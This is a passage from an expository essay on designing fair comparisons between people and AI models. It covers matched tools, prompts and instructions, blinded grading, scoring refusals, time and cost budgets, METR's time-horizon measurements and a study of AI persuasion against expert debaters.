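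The argument for equivalent rather than identical tools is the same as the earlier one for species-fair comparison. A task can be different for a person and a model even when the interface is identical. A person can take in a coloured grid at a glance, but if she got it as 4,096 characters of text, she would spend the session decoding it, and her score would be a poor measure of her reasoning. A model that handles text well but images badly has the reverse problem. In practice, ARC Prize uses different interfaces, giving models text and people a screen.

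ARC Prize argues that the text format isn't what holds models back, because Opus 4.6 did well on one game with text alone. But the harness in that test let the model run Python on its record of the game, so the model may have used code to read the grid. The result doesn't settle whether a model without code can read the grid as well as a person can.

Equivalence is a weak standard if speed doesn't count, because almost any two tools are then equivalent. Someone with a pencil can average 10,000 numbers given enough time. So the operations have to be practical within the time allowed, which for large calculations means giving people a computer too.

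Functional equivalence is the better standard for comparing a model with people, provided the researcher lists the operations in advance and tests them separately. Before an ARC-style game, she could ask the model and the participants to name the colour of a given cell and to repeat the move they made 20 turns ago. If the model fails, she should fix the interface before measuring reasoning. A distinction made by François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, is useful for deciding which aids to allow. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any customer can use. He concedes that this creates "a potential parity issue" between companies, but finds it tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost.

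Matching tools between the assisted and control groups doesn't pose this difficulty, because both groups consist of people and can use the same laptops and software. If the chatbot can run code, that ability is part of what the assisted group gets by having access to it. The control group still needs its own way to run code if such people would normally have one.

### A worked example

Suppose a city publishes a year of bike-hire records and a picture of its station map. The task is to find the five stations that lose the largest share of riders on rainy days and chart the result. The study includes all four groups and is meant to give them equal conditions. The table lists what each group would have in a first draft of the design.

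| Tool | Control and assisted groups | Expert analysts | Model alone | Remove the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Assisted group only, through the public app | None | The same model, through a bare harness | Keep the assisted group's access, which is the factor under study; give the model-alone run the app's tools |
| Running code | Python on the laptop | Python on the laptop | None | Yes: same Python libraries and data files |
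| Spreadsheet and calculator | Yes | Yes | None | No, once the model can run code |
| Statistics software | Free package | Paid package | None | Yes: the free package for everyone |
| Weather database | Website, one day at a time | Website, one day at a time | Whole year through a program | Yes: one file with the year's records for everyone |
| Station map | Picture on screen | Picture on screen | Short description in words | Yes: send the picture and check that the model can read the station names |
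| Notes and memory | Paper and their own memory | Paper and their own memory | Reasoning discarded after each step | Yes: retain the reasoning and provide a notes file |
| Ready-made script for bike-hire data | None | None | Built into the harness | Yes: delete it, because it does part of the task |
| Way of giving commands | Mouse and keyboard | Mouse and keyboard | Text | No: all can open, filter and plot the data |

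The bare harness would also be a problem in a study of real use. The public app can run code, so if the assisted group beat a model that couldn't, the researcher might credit the people with a gain that came from the app.

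## Matching instructions and grading

Two groups with the same sources and tools can still get different amounts of help in understanding what to do. A tax recruit who doesn't know she should attach her calculations may lose marks for leaving them out, even though attaching them would have taken a minute. People and models can learn what kind of answer will score well from instructions, examples, practice, feedback and the marking criteria.

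### How each kind of help raises scores

The wording of a task can change a model's score by several points even if the questions stay the same. In a radiology study, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, the model was 5 percentage points more accurate with a prompt that got it to reason step by step than with a default prompt.

Identical wording doesn't guarantee an equal effect on people and models, though. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, describes an experiment in which people and five models wrote stories about sequences of film images. A longer prompt, which directed attention to each image, lowered people's average coherence score from 0.50 to 0.48 and Qwen3-VL's from 0.45 to 0.41, but raised Llama 4 Scout's from 0.32 to 0.38. People scored highest with both prompts, but their lead over Llama 4 Scout shrank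 from 0.18 to 0.10.

Translation also changes the wording. In *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, models read the cases in English and physicians read them in Chinese, so each side probably worked in a language that suited it. *Evolving Consultation*, a study of eye specialists, used Japanese for both sides and acknowledges that the models might have done better in English.

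Worked examples show the expected format and level of detail, but they can also reveal the method. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) tested sentences that readers tend to misread at first. Its prompts to models included examples with questions and correct answers, but none contained the misleading structure. It averaged the results over eight versions of the prompt so that the outcome did not depend on a single ordering of the examples.

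For people, the equivalent is a practice round, which is hard to match exactly because people have less time and remember what they see. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) taught people and models an invented verb, "blorked". The models were trained on 160 sentences built from ten templates, while people saw all ten templates but only some of the sentences. The researchers also used a separate set of sentences with the models but didn't show it to people, who would have learned from it. The paper reports how the exposure differed and why.

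Feedback shows which reading of the instructions the researcher intends. The marking criteria help even more, since they can be used as a checklist. A model can benefit from both without either appearing in its prompt. If an engineer writes twenty drafts of a prompt and keeps the one that scores best, the final wording reflects twenty rounds of feedback that no human participant received.

### Nested sentences

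A dispute over grammar tests shows how much preparation can matter. Linguists use nested sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red" to test whether a reader follows the structure of a sentence or just matches each verb to the nearest noun. Here, "holds" has to agree with "man", and "are" with "keys".

*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) reports an experiment in which 61 Italian students read 540 sentences one word at a time, at two words a second, and judged whether each sentence was correct. They knew that some sentences would contain errors, did 40 practice sentences at the start of each of two sessions, and saw "Bravo!" or "Peccato..." ("Too bad...") after every answer. Even so, they did only slightly better than chance on the inner verb of the hardest sentences.

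The feedback may have raised the students' scores without improving their grammar. The researchers measured how many errors the students missed, and up to two thirds of the sentences contained an error. A student who learned to answer "incorrect" when in doubt would have missed fewer errors.

Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues then tested four versions of GPT-2 in English in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021). They gave each model the bare sentence and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to the right verb form than to the wrong one. The models were nearly perfect on short nested sentences. When the sentences had three more words, such as "near the cabinet", the models fell below chance on the inner verb for one combination of singular and plural nouns. The human results used for comparison came from the Italian experiment.

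The Italian team had argued that their comparison was fair because long nested sentences are rare both in ordinary language and in their model's training text. Their comparison matched people and models on experience with the language but not with the task.

Andrew Lampinen pointed out the mismatch in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?*, first released in 2022. He put either two or eight example sentences in the prompts of two versions of Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind. Lappin reports that with two examples, the smaller version, with 7 billion parameters, did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex sentences. The 70-billion-parameter version did better than people on almost every structure, and both versions improved with eight examples. Millière and Rathkopf add that the models handled deeper nesting than any tested in people.

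Lampinen then reanalysed the human results. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), people seemed to perform near chance the first few times they encountered the difficult structures, even after training. Comparing untrained models with untrained people might therefore have shown little or no human advantage.

Lampinen used different models from Lakretz and colleagues, so the examples weren't the only change. But GPT-3, which was far larger than GPT-2, also failed to beat chance on the hardest sentences when it was given no examples, and both Chinchilla models did better with eight examples than with two. The prompt therefore probably accounts for much of the difference. The preparation still wasn't equal, but the inequality mostly favoured people, who had 80 practice sentences and hundreds of rounds of feedback. The result undermines the claim that these models lacked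 an ability people have, though it doesn't show that models and people process such sentences in the same way.

### Removing the preparation instead

Lampinen gave the models some of the help that people had received, while Webson, Loo and colleagues, in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023), withheld that help from people. Earlier work by Webson and a colleague had found that models answered well even when their instructions were irrelevant or misleading. It had treated this as a sign that models don't understand instructions as people do, but nobody had checked how people would respond to such instructions.

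The underlying task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Webson and colleagues gave each online participant a single test question, with no practice, examples or feedback. They then asked four control questions to check the participant's competence, placing them after the test question so that they couldn't act as practice. The researchers collected 597 responses, excluded 93 participants who answered too fast, and gave four models the same test questions.

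People were less predictable than the earlier work had assumed. When the "instruction" was a remark about Middle English, people still worked out the intended task and scored 0.79, while the models scored between 0.67 and 0.83. When the instruction asked for a different task, such as judging whether two sentences were paraphrases, people did that task. Two of the older models, T0++ and Flan-T5, often judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, regardless of the wording. GPT-4 behaved more like people, though inconsistently. Even this careful design didn't equalise prior practice, because Flan-T5's training had included the same kind of question.

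In a small pilot, researchers gave students 32 questions each. In one condition, they marked every answer by the original task, even when the instructions set a different one. A student asked to judge paraphrases soon switched to the original task because that earned marks. Of the students asked to judge grammar, one eventually worked out the original task and another stayed confused. Feedback can therefore override written instructions, so a researcher who gives feedback to only one group may have set the groups different tasks.

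Webson and colleagues conclude that giving a model a few examples is probably the better way to find out what it can do. They say their own set-up may be contrived, since most psychology experiments include practice. But they don't dismiss tests without examples, which measure how well a model copes with unfamiliar instructions. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the lesson about preparation still applies.

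### Auxiliary task demands

Millière and Rathkopf offer a general account of these mistakes, based partly on Lampinen's work. An *auxiliary task demand* is something a test requires besides the ability it is supposed to measure, and that lowers the score of someone who has the ability. People given instructions and practice face lower demands of this kind than a model given a bare prompt.

In one example, researchers tested whether models could distinguish "Every child has studied" from "Every child have studied". Asking a model which sentence was better often gave worse results than comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences. Answering the question requires judging grammar, which is a different ability from using grammar correctly.

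Letter puzzles with a scrambled alphabet are another example. Models did worse on these than on puzzles with the normal alphabet, and some researchers concluded that models couldn't reason by analogy. Others replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in a list, which is trivial for a person with the list in view but hard for a model that can't run code.

As with the allowances Firestone recommends, a researcher should test whether a supposed auxiliary demand explains a low score. If a chatbot does badly on a tax return it must submit in a rigid file format, the researcher can ask for the same figures in plain text. If the score rises, the format was part of the problem, and if it doesn't, the chatbot probably has trouble with tax.

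Whether a demand is auxiliary depends on what the study is meant to measure. If the tax office accepts only a particular file format, a study of real use should require that format.

### Physicians and a researcher's prompt

A well-known medical trial had the opposite mismatch, with better instructions for the model than for the people using it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose up to six cases in an hour, either with conventional resources alone or with GPT-4 as well. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an estimated uplift of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

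Goh and colleagues wrote the prompt for the model-alone runs, revised it repeatedly following established advice on prompt design, and used it with the full text and questions of every case. They deliberately gave the physicians no training in writing prompts, because hospitals were introducing chatbots with little or no staff training. Of the 25 physicians who had the chatbot, 16 had never used such a model or used one less than once a month.

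The trial is therefore a fair test of what access alone did for these physicians. But the 76% score came from physicians writing their own prompts, while the 92% score came from a prompt refined by researchers. The same research team developed the rubric, and the article doesn't say which cases they used to try out drafts of the prompt. If they used the six test cases, the prompt may have fitted the test unusually well. The gap could also have arisen because physicians entered incomplete information or rejected good advice. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the trial didn't test any of the proposed explanations.

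One way to separate them would be to give another group of physicians the researchers' prompt. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *From Tool to Teammate*, with 70 physicians and the same set of cases. They built their own instructions into a customised GPT-4 and showed participants how to paste in each case. The model-alone answers came from the same customised version.

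| | Goh and colleagues (median) | Everett and colleagues (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without the model | 74% | 75% |
| Physicians with the model | 76% | 85% (model first), 82% (model second) |
| Model alone | 92% | 87% in the results, 90% in the abstract |

The model's lead over physicians who used it was 16 points in the earlier trial and between 2 and 8 in the later one, depending on the group and on which of the two model-alone figures is right. The smaller lead fits the idea that poor prompts had held physicians back, but doesn't prove it, because the later trial also added a demonstration, a facilitator who could help, and a set sequence of steps. The later trial also had no separate control group. The 75% comes from the first answers of physicians who then consulted the model and revised them, so part of their gain could reflect a second look at the case.

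A model may not follow an instruction in its prompt. Everett and colleagues told the model to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but in the transcripts the physician's answer still appeared to influence the model.

Other trials have found uplift under different conditions. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided how to treat patients, with or without GPT-4. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that the model raised scores by 6.5 points, but warns that the difference from the diagnostic trial could come from the task, the information available, the scoring or how physicians used the model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students got 77.5% of diagnoses right with a model and 32.4% without. Everyone in the assisted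 group had used language models before, but the students also had far more room to improve than practising physicians. How to train participants is a separate design decision. For the model-alone run, the researcher should at least report who wrote the prompt, how many drafts they tried and on which cases, and whether they had seen the rubric.

### Tying every mark to an instruction

A rubric is fair only if every group has been asked for what it rewards. The researcher can check this by listing each criterion beside the words in each group's instructions that call for it. In the tax study, the list might look like this:

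| Criterion | Marks | Instructions for people | Prompt for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes income from both countries | 6 | "Report all income" | "Report all income" |
| Claims relief from double taxation | 4 | Nothing | "Check for double taxation" |
| Attaches calculations | 3 | "Show your calculations" | "Show your calculations" |
| Gives the date of the move | 2 | "State when you moved" | Nothing |
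| Calculates the tax due | 5 | "State the tax due" | "State the tax due" |

If everyone did exactly what the text asked and no more, people could score 16 out of 20 and the chatbot 18. The chatbot would lead by 2 points before anyone's knowledge of tax affected the scores.

Anyone could supply the date, so the chatbot's prompt should ask for it. Noticing the risk of double taxation, however, is part of an accountant's skill. If the researcher wants to test that skill, she should delete the hint from the chatbot's prompt and leave the criterion in the rubric. If she only wants to know who can calculate the relief, she should give everyone the hint. The instructions can leave out some criteria, as long as they leave out the same ones for every group.

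She should also check the table for instructions that earn no marks. A conscientious participant may spend twenty minutes on such an instruction while another skips it. Everyone should get the same information about how many marks each part carries.

The way a rubric distributes marks also affects the comparison. On the 19-point rubric that both diagnostic trials used, the final diagnosis earned at most 2 points, while evidence for and against the three candidate diagnoses earned up to 12. A physician with an hour for six cases may settle on the right diagnosis but write only brief notes, while a model can fill every box in very little time. This weighting is reasonable if the aim is to measure written reasoning, but a higher score may not mean more accurate diagnosis.

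### Grading without knowing who wrote the answer

Graders who know that a model wrote an answer may mark it more harshly or more generously. Goh and colleagues therefore mixed the model's answers with the physicians' and hid the source. Graders might still recognise the model's answers by their style, since a model may write longer and more evenly than a physician in a hurry. If assisted participants paste in the model's sentences, graders could recognise their answers too, and grading bias could then distort the measured uplift despite random assignment.

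A shared answer form removes many of the clues. Participants in both diagnostic trials filled in a grid with up to three diagnoses and up to three next steps. The customised model in the later trial produced five diagnoses and seven next steps, so Everett and colleagues graded only its top three diagnoses and first three steps. This matched the length but may have disadvantaged the model. They mention an instruction to rank the diagnoses but none to rank the steps, so the first three steps may not have been its best.

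Someone outside the grading team can edit free-text answers by removing headings and bullet points, correcting spelling, and reducing each answer to a plain list of claims. This editor shouldn't know the rubric and should treat all groups' answers alike, because an editor who tidies a confused human answer may also improve its content. A second person can check a sample of the edited answers against the originals.

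Length can raise a score even if the grader doesn't prefer longer answers. Suppose a rubric gives one mark for finding each of five mistakes in a tax return. An accountant lists four mistakes, all genuine, and scores 4. A chatbot lists fifteen, of which five are genuine and ten are false, and scores 5. To keep the rubric from partly measuring how much each side wrote, the researcher can either deduct marks for false warnings or limit everyone to listing five mistakes.

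Polished prose can also make a weak argument look sound. To measure this, the researcher can rewrite twenty answers in smoother, longer prose, keeping the same claims, and give the original and rewritten versions to different graders. If the rewritten versions average a point more, style is worth about a point. She can also have graders guess the source of each answer. If half the answers are human and graders identify 80 out of 100 correctly, the blinding hasn't worked. A more direct test is to compare blinded with unblinded marks, as Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026) did with physicians' ratings of model answers in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*.

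Graders can agree and still share a bias. Agreement was substantial in the first diagnostic trial (a weighted kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement) and very high in the second (an intraclass correlation of 0.91), but two graders who both reward fluent prose will agree even when both are wrong. Graders who designed the rubric or hope for a particular result may also share a bias. Some graders in *Evolving Consultation* were also study authors. The study anonymized the answers and randomized their order to limit bias.

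The researcher should pilot the rubric on answers from every group. If she writes it after reading only human answers, it may omit a correct solution that people rarely think of.

### Scoring refusals

A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. There are three main ways to handle it in a model-alone run, and the right one depends on the question.

| Rule | Question it answers | Main weakness |
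|---|---|---|
| Score it as zero | What does the product deliver as sold? | A capable model that refuses looks the same as one that doesn't know |
| Exclude the question for every group | How good are the answers when the model gives one? | The remaining questions may not be typical |
| Test a version without safeguards | What could the model contribute if its safeguards failed? | Only the developer may have such a version, and it may differ in other ways |

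Before relying on a version without safeguards, evaluators should compare it with the ordinary version on harmless tasks of similar difficulty, because removing the refusals could also have changed the quality of its answers. If no such version is available, they can report the bounds described earlier and the number of refusals.

Evaluators can exclude refusals only when scoring the model alone. If an assisted participant finds a rule on the tax office's website after the chatbot refuses to help, her answer belongs in the results. Removing such answers only from the assisted group would undo the balance created by random assignment.

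The rule also has to cover blank answers. A question that a person leaves blank because she doesn't know the answer should count as wrong under all three rules. If she declines because the question makes her uneasy, that is closer to a model's refusal, so the form should let her say so. A technical failure, such as a lost connection, should lead to a new attempt.

Repeating a question after a refusal can lower the refusal rate. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* allowed up to two more attempts after a refusal. If a model had an independent 20% chance of refusing on each attempt, three attempts would leave 0.8% of questions unanswered (0.2³). The reduction could be much smaller in this study, because it used a setting that makes a model's replies nearly the same each time. Evaluators should fix the number of attempts in advance and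 report first-attempt refusals separately.

### A check before launch

Most missing instructions are easy to find if someone looks at what each group will actually receive. The following check can take less than a day for a short task:

1. Copy the text from the participants' screen and from the log of what the harness sends to the model. The master document isn't enough, because sections can disappear when someone transfers them to another system.
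2. Compare the versions with a program that highlights differences, and write down a reason for each one.
3. For each version, write an answer that does everything the text asks, correctly, and nothing more. Have a grader mark it with the final rubric. It should get full marks, apart from any criteria that deliberately test what people notice without a hint.
4. Ask someone outside the team to read one version and list what a good answer should contain. Compare the list with the rubric.
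5. Run a small pilot with every group and look at the marks for each criterion. If one group never earns a mark that another earns easily, check the instructions before concluding anything about ability.

The third step would have caught the section missing from the long virology task, because a perfect answer to the human version would have scored 7 out of 10. Anyone who edits the instructions or the rubric after the check, even to fix a typo, should repeat the first three steps.

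## Matching time, attempts and effort

Giving a person and a model four hours each doesn't give them the same opportunity. In that time, the person gets tired and probably finishes one answer, while the model can write dozens, or several copies of it can work at once, as in the ARTEMIS security test. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, enough for gold, within the 4.5-hour limit, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Such a time limit doesn't cap how much a model writes or how many approaches it tries in parallel.

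People also spend part of a session on things other than the problem. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings of 50 attempts at software tasks by people working for METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. They also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they needed to know. A model does both much faster, so a short time limit favours it.

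### Four ways to set a budget

Suppose an accountant charges £60 an hour and takes an hour to complete a tax return, while a chatbot takes 2 minutes and costs £0.50 per return. There are at least four ways to give them equal budgets.

| Rule | Accountant | Chatbot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal hours | One hour | One hour, enough for 30 returns in a row | Speed buys the chatbot extra attempts |
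| Equal cost | £60 | £60, enough for 120 returns | Prices change, and checking also costs money |
| Equal attempts | One return | One return | An attempt can take two minutes or a week |
| Until neither improves | Perhaps three hours | Perhaps ten returns | Someone has to decide when improvement has stopped |

Giving the model and the human equal hours makes sense for work with a real deadline, and giving them equal attempts makes sense when mistakes can't be undone. Matching them on cost is useful to an employer choosing between a person and a model. For claims about the most a model or an expert can do, it works best to let each side continue until it stops improving, because a tighter limit could hold one side back.

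An equal-cost rule usually gives the model a large budget. Kwa and colleagues priced an expert's time at $143.61 an hour, based on a Google engineer's salary. More than 80% of the models' successful runs cost less than a tenth of what the expert would have cost for the same task. The models did better with larger budgets, but most stopped improving well before they reached their budget limits.

Those costs also leave out failed runs and the time needed to check each run. Suppose a task takes an expert an hour, a run costs as much as 6 minutes of her time, and 30% of runs succeed, so she needs 3.3 runs on average. If she takes 10 minutes to check each one, a correct result costs the equivalent of 53 minutes of her time, slightly less than doing the task herself. If checking takes 15 minutes, it costs the equivalent of 70 minutes, which is more than doing the task herself. When METR tested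 models on real problems in its own software, the people who maintained the code took 3.5 minutes on average to check a solution. Three of the six problems had taken them only 5 minutes to fix.

### Success over repeated attempts

If a model succeeds on 30% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). But the person using the model needs one answer, so somebody has to choose among the five.

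| How the final answer is chosen | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|
| Only one attempt | 30% |
| Five attempts, pick one at random | 30% |
| Five attempts, perfect checker | 83% |
| Five attempts, fallible checker | 61% |
| Five attempts, majority vote, all wrong answers identical | 16% |

The fallible checker in the table accepts 90% of right attempts and 20% of wrong ones, and submits the first attempt she accepts. She accepts an attempt with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. Of the attempts she accepts, 0.27 / 0.41, or 66%, are right. She accepts at least one of the five attempts 93% of the time, so she submits a right one with probability 0.93 × 0.66 = 0.61. Even with unlimited attempts, she would be right only 66% of the time.

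The 83% is therefore a fair score when a reliable check is available, such as a program's tests. On a tax return, a novice may be unable to tell which attempts are good, and her chance of success could stay close to 30%. An uplift evaluation that reports a model's best of five in effect assumes that the novice can pick the best attempt as well as an expert could.

The calculation also assumes that every attempt at a task has the same chance of success, independently of the others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Applying its 50% average to every task would predict at least one success in five attempts on 97% of them. The true figure is probably no more than about two thirds, because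 more attempts don't help on the tasks it always fails. Evaluators should calculate success over repeated attempts for each task and then average the results.

Repeated attempts by one person aren't independent, because she remembers the earlier ones. The nearest human equivalent to five fresh runs of a model is five people with one attempt each. Suppose an accountant has a 50% chance of getting a tax return right, and the model has a 30% chance on each run. One accountant does better than one run. With a perfect checker to pick out any correct return, five runs have an 83% chance of producing one, which is better than one accountant's 50% but worse than the 97% chance for five accountants with the same checker.

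### RE-Bench

In November 2024, METR released RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning engineering. One task is to make a training script run faster without changing what it does. Another is to repair a language model after someone has scrambled part of it. A program scores each result on a continuous scale, so there is usually something left to improve.

The people came from the same pool as METR's other human testers. They were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They had about five years' relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They had eight hours per task and were told to score as high as possible. They could also use AI tools, which Kwa and colleagues say may have raised their scores. METR therefore compared models alone with an AI-assisted group and had no unassisted control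 group.

Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2025) reports that the best AI systems scored four times as high as human experts with a two-hour time budget, but the experts scored twice as high as the AI systems with 32 hours. Each result is accurate, but reporting only one would hide that the ranking depended on the time budget.

Each person's run on RE-Bench lasted about eight hours, so a 32-hour human score must combine several runs, for example by taking the best of four. This differs from one expert working for 32 hours, who could build on what she learned on the first day but might also get stuck with a bad plan. Picking the best run is easy on RE-Bench because a program scores the runs. The human lead at 32 hours might be smaller in work where a manager has to choose between four plausible results.

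### What METR's later work changed

RE-Bench's result is now out of date. Kwa and colleagues included its seven tasks in a larger set and counted a model as successful if it matched the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 11% of its runs, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, succeeded in 40%. If people's scores were spread evenly around their average, a randomly chosen person would reach it about half the time, so o3 was already not far behind people.

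METR also stopped fixing the time budget. For most tasks, it now times people and then estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the model works. METR finds that when models succeed, they are typically several times faster than people.

Models have since become too capable for this test as well. In a progress report for February 2026, METR described even its enlarged task set as nearly saturated, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In April it also reported early results from MirrorCode, a coding benchmark on which, by METR's account, agents can already complete some tasks that would take people weeks. The lead people held at 32 hours in 2024 is therefore no reason to expect that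 they would win today on any task that is long enough.

The horizon depends heavily on who is being timed. METR's testers are skilled, but they know little or nothing about the project each task belongs to. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving contractors some of the problems in METR's own code. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. Overall, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers.

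Like the contractors, the models in that test, including GPT-4o and o1, didn't know the code, so the contractors were the closer match. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times but were worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. This means an "80-minute task" that a model can do could take a maintainer five minutes. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours.

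### Pay and stopping rules

METR's testers earned bonuses for completing a task and for completing it faster than others. This made sense for measuring speed, but it also rewarded quick guesses and giving up, because testers could then move on to a task where they expected to earn more. The post *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* adds that METR mostly cut people off at eight hours and averaged only the successful attempts. In HCAST, the main set of longer tasks, 286 of about 460 attempts succeeded.

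Leaving out the people who didn't finish makes long tasks look shorter. Suppose eight people try a task. Four finish, after 2, 3, 4 and 6 hours, and the other four are still working when the researcher stops them at eight hours. The typical time among those who finished is about 3.5 hours, but half the group needed more than eight. A model that succeeds on this task gets credit for a 3.5-hour task, which understates what it can do.

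The choice of average also affects the time estimates. METR uses the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very long times. For two people who take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) estimates that ordinary averages would make its times about 25% longer. METR also notes that top engineers would be faster than its testers, so timing them instead would give shorter times.

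Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the testers themselves. It was about 90 minutes, shorter than o3's 110 minutes, even though METR paid the testers for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues caution that the two figures aren't directly comparable and attribute the low human result largely to the way METR paid people, so the comparison doesn't show that AI had overtaken professional programmers in 2025.

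The blog post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses these human results to define a different measure, the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than METR's testers. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months by METR's usual measure over the same period.

The problem is that the new measure depends on where two curves cross. In METR's model, the chance of success on a task that takes people time *t* depends on β(log *h* − log *t*), where *h* is the horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with *h*₁ and β₁, and people with *h*₂ and β₂, the curves cross at

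log *t* = (β₁ log *h*₁ − β₂ log *h*₂) / (β₁ − β₂)

If success rates fall almost equally steeply for the model and the humans, a small change in the human results can greatly move the point where their curves cross. The post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* takes its title from a figure equal to about 840,000 years. In the discussion, its author says the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 would be 35.9 minutes if well-paid people did about twice as well on METR's longest tasks. METR's own estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The author argues that using better-paid testers would only delay the estimated date of human-level performance from early to late 2026. That may be right, but a figure so sensitive to testers' pay shouldn't be used to describe any single model.

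Pay can also have a small effect. *ChatBench* (2025), a study of people answering questions with and without a chatbot, ran one pilot that rewarded correct answers and one that didn't. With the reward, accuracy was higher in 19 of 27 comparisons on maths questions, and people's conversations with the chatbot were slightly longer. The questions were short, though, and debugging a program for six hours takes more persistence.

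Models also give up too early, as o1 did in 16 of the 32 failed runs that Kwa and colleagues examined, so a fair stopping rule has to cover both models and people. The researcher can set a minimum working time, ask participants who want to stop to check their answer once more, and have the harness send the model the same request. She should record scores at several points and count people who give up as failures when she compares success rates. In comparisons of time, she should treat the time they spent as a minimum, since they would have needed longer to finish. McCaslin and colleagues also suggest reporting how long people spent on a typical question. In the biology study, where experts had less time per question than novices, this would show whether the time limit stopped the experts.

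### Debaters against a faster writer

Some researchers have tried much harder to get people to perform at their best. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI models and several groups of people changed strangers' minds about British policy issues. The text conversations typically lasted 14 minutes and allowed up to ten exchanges. The table gives the average change in agreement, on a 100-point scale, compared with people who chatted with an AI about something non-political.

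| Persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | £12 | None | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | £24 | 3 hours' practice | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 8 hours' paid research, 1.5 hours' practice | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | £30 | 16 hours' paid preparation, 7 hours' practice | 9.7 |

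The AI models changed agreement by about 13 points. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They also earned a bonus on each conversation based on how they did relative to the AI. Of the 56 debaters, 43 returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Coaching raised their result by only 1 point, which could have been chance.

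The biggest inequality was in writing speed. Debaters averaged 54 words and 95 seconds per reply, while the AI averaged 294 words in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a condition in which the AI waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote messages about as long as the debaters'.

The models followed word limits only loosely, so the researchers reset each model's target every day so that its final average message length would match the debaters'. If *E* is the desired average, *M* the model's average so far and *p* the share of the data already collected, the new target is (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*). For example, if the desired average is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of the data, its new target is (51 − 24) / 0.6 = 45 words. This matches the averages, but individual messages could still be much longer or shorter.

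Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The AI still wrote more than the debaters, roughly 350 words per conversation to their 280, because it averaged 6.4 exchanges and they averaged 4.7. Without the limits, it wrote about 1,900 words. The researchers changed speed and length together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. They suspect that the drop in factual claims, from about 37 per conversation to 12, was important.

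AI therefore out-persuades experts in real use, where the chatbot's speed counts, and ties with them under more equal conditions.

Even as a test of real use, the main comparison had restrictions that probably put the human persuaders at a disadvantage. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and the human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. Someone who had spent eight hours researching an issue had to retype every fact. The researchers acknowledge that this may have slowed people down. They could have let the debaters save their own prepared paragraphs on the platform under supervision and insert them during a conversation.

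Fatigue doesn't seem to explain the result, because people often held several conversations in a row without doing worse as they went on. This is reassuring for 14-minute chats but is little evidence about an eight-hour programming task. The canvassers earned more than four times as much per hour as the debaters and did slightly worse, but the two groups also differed in their members and preparation, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pay.

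### Average person or best person

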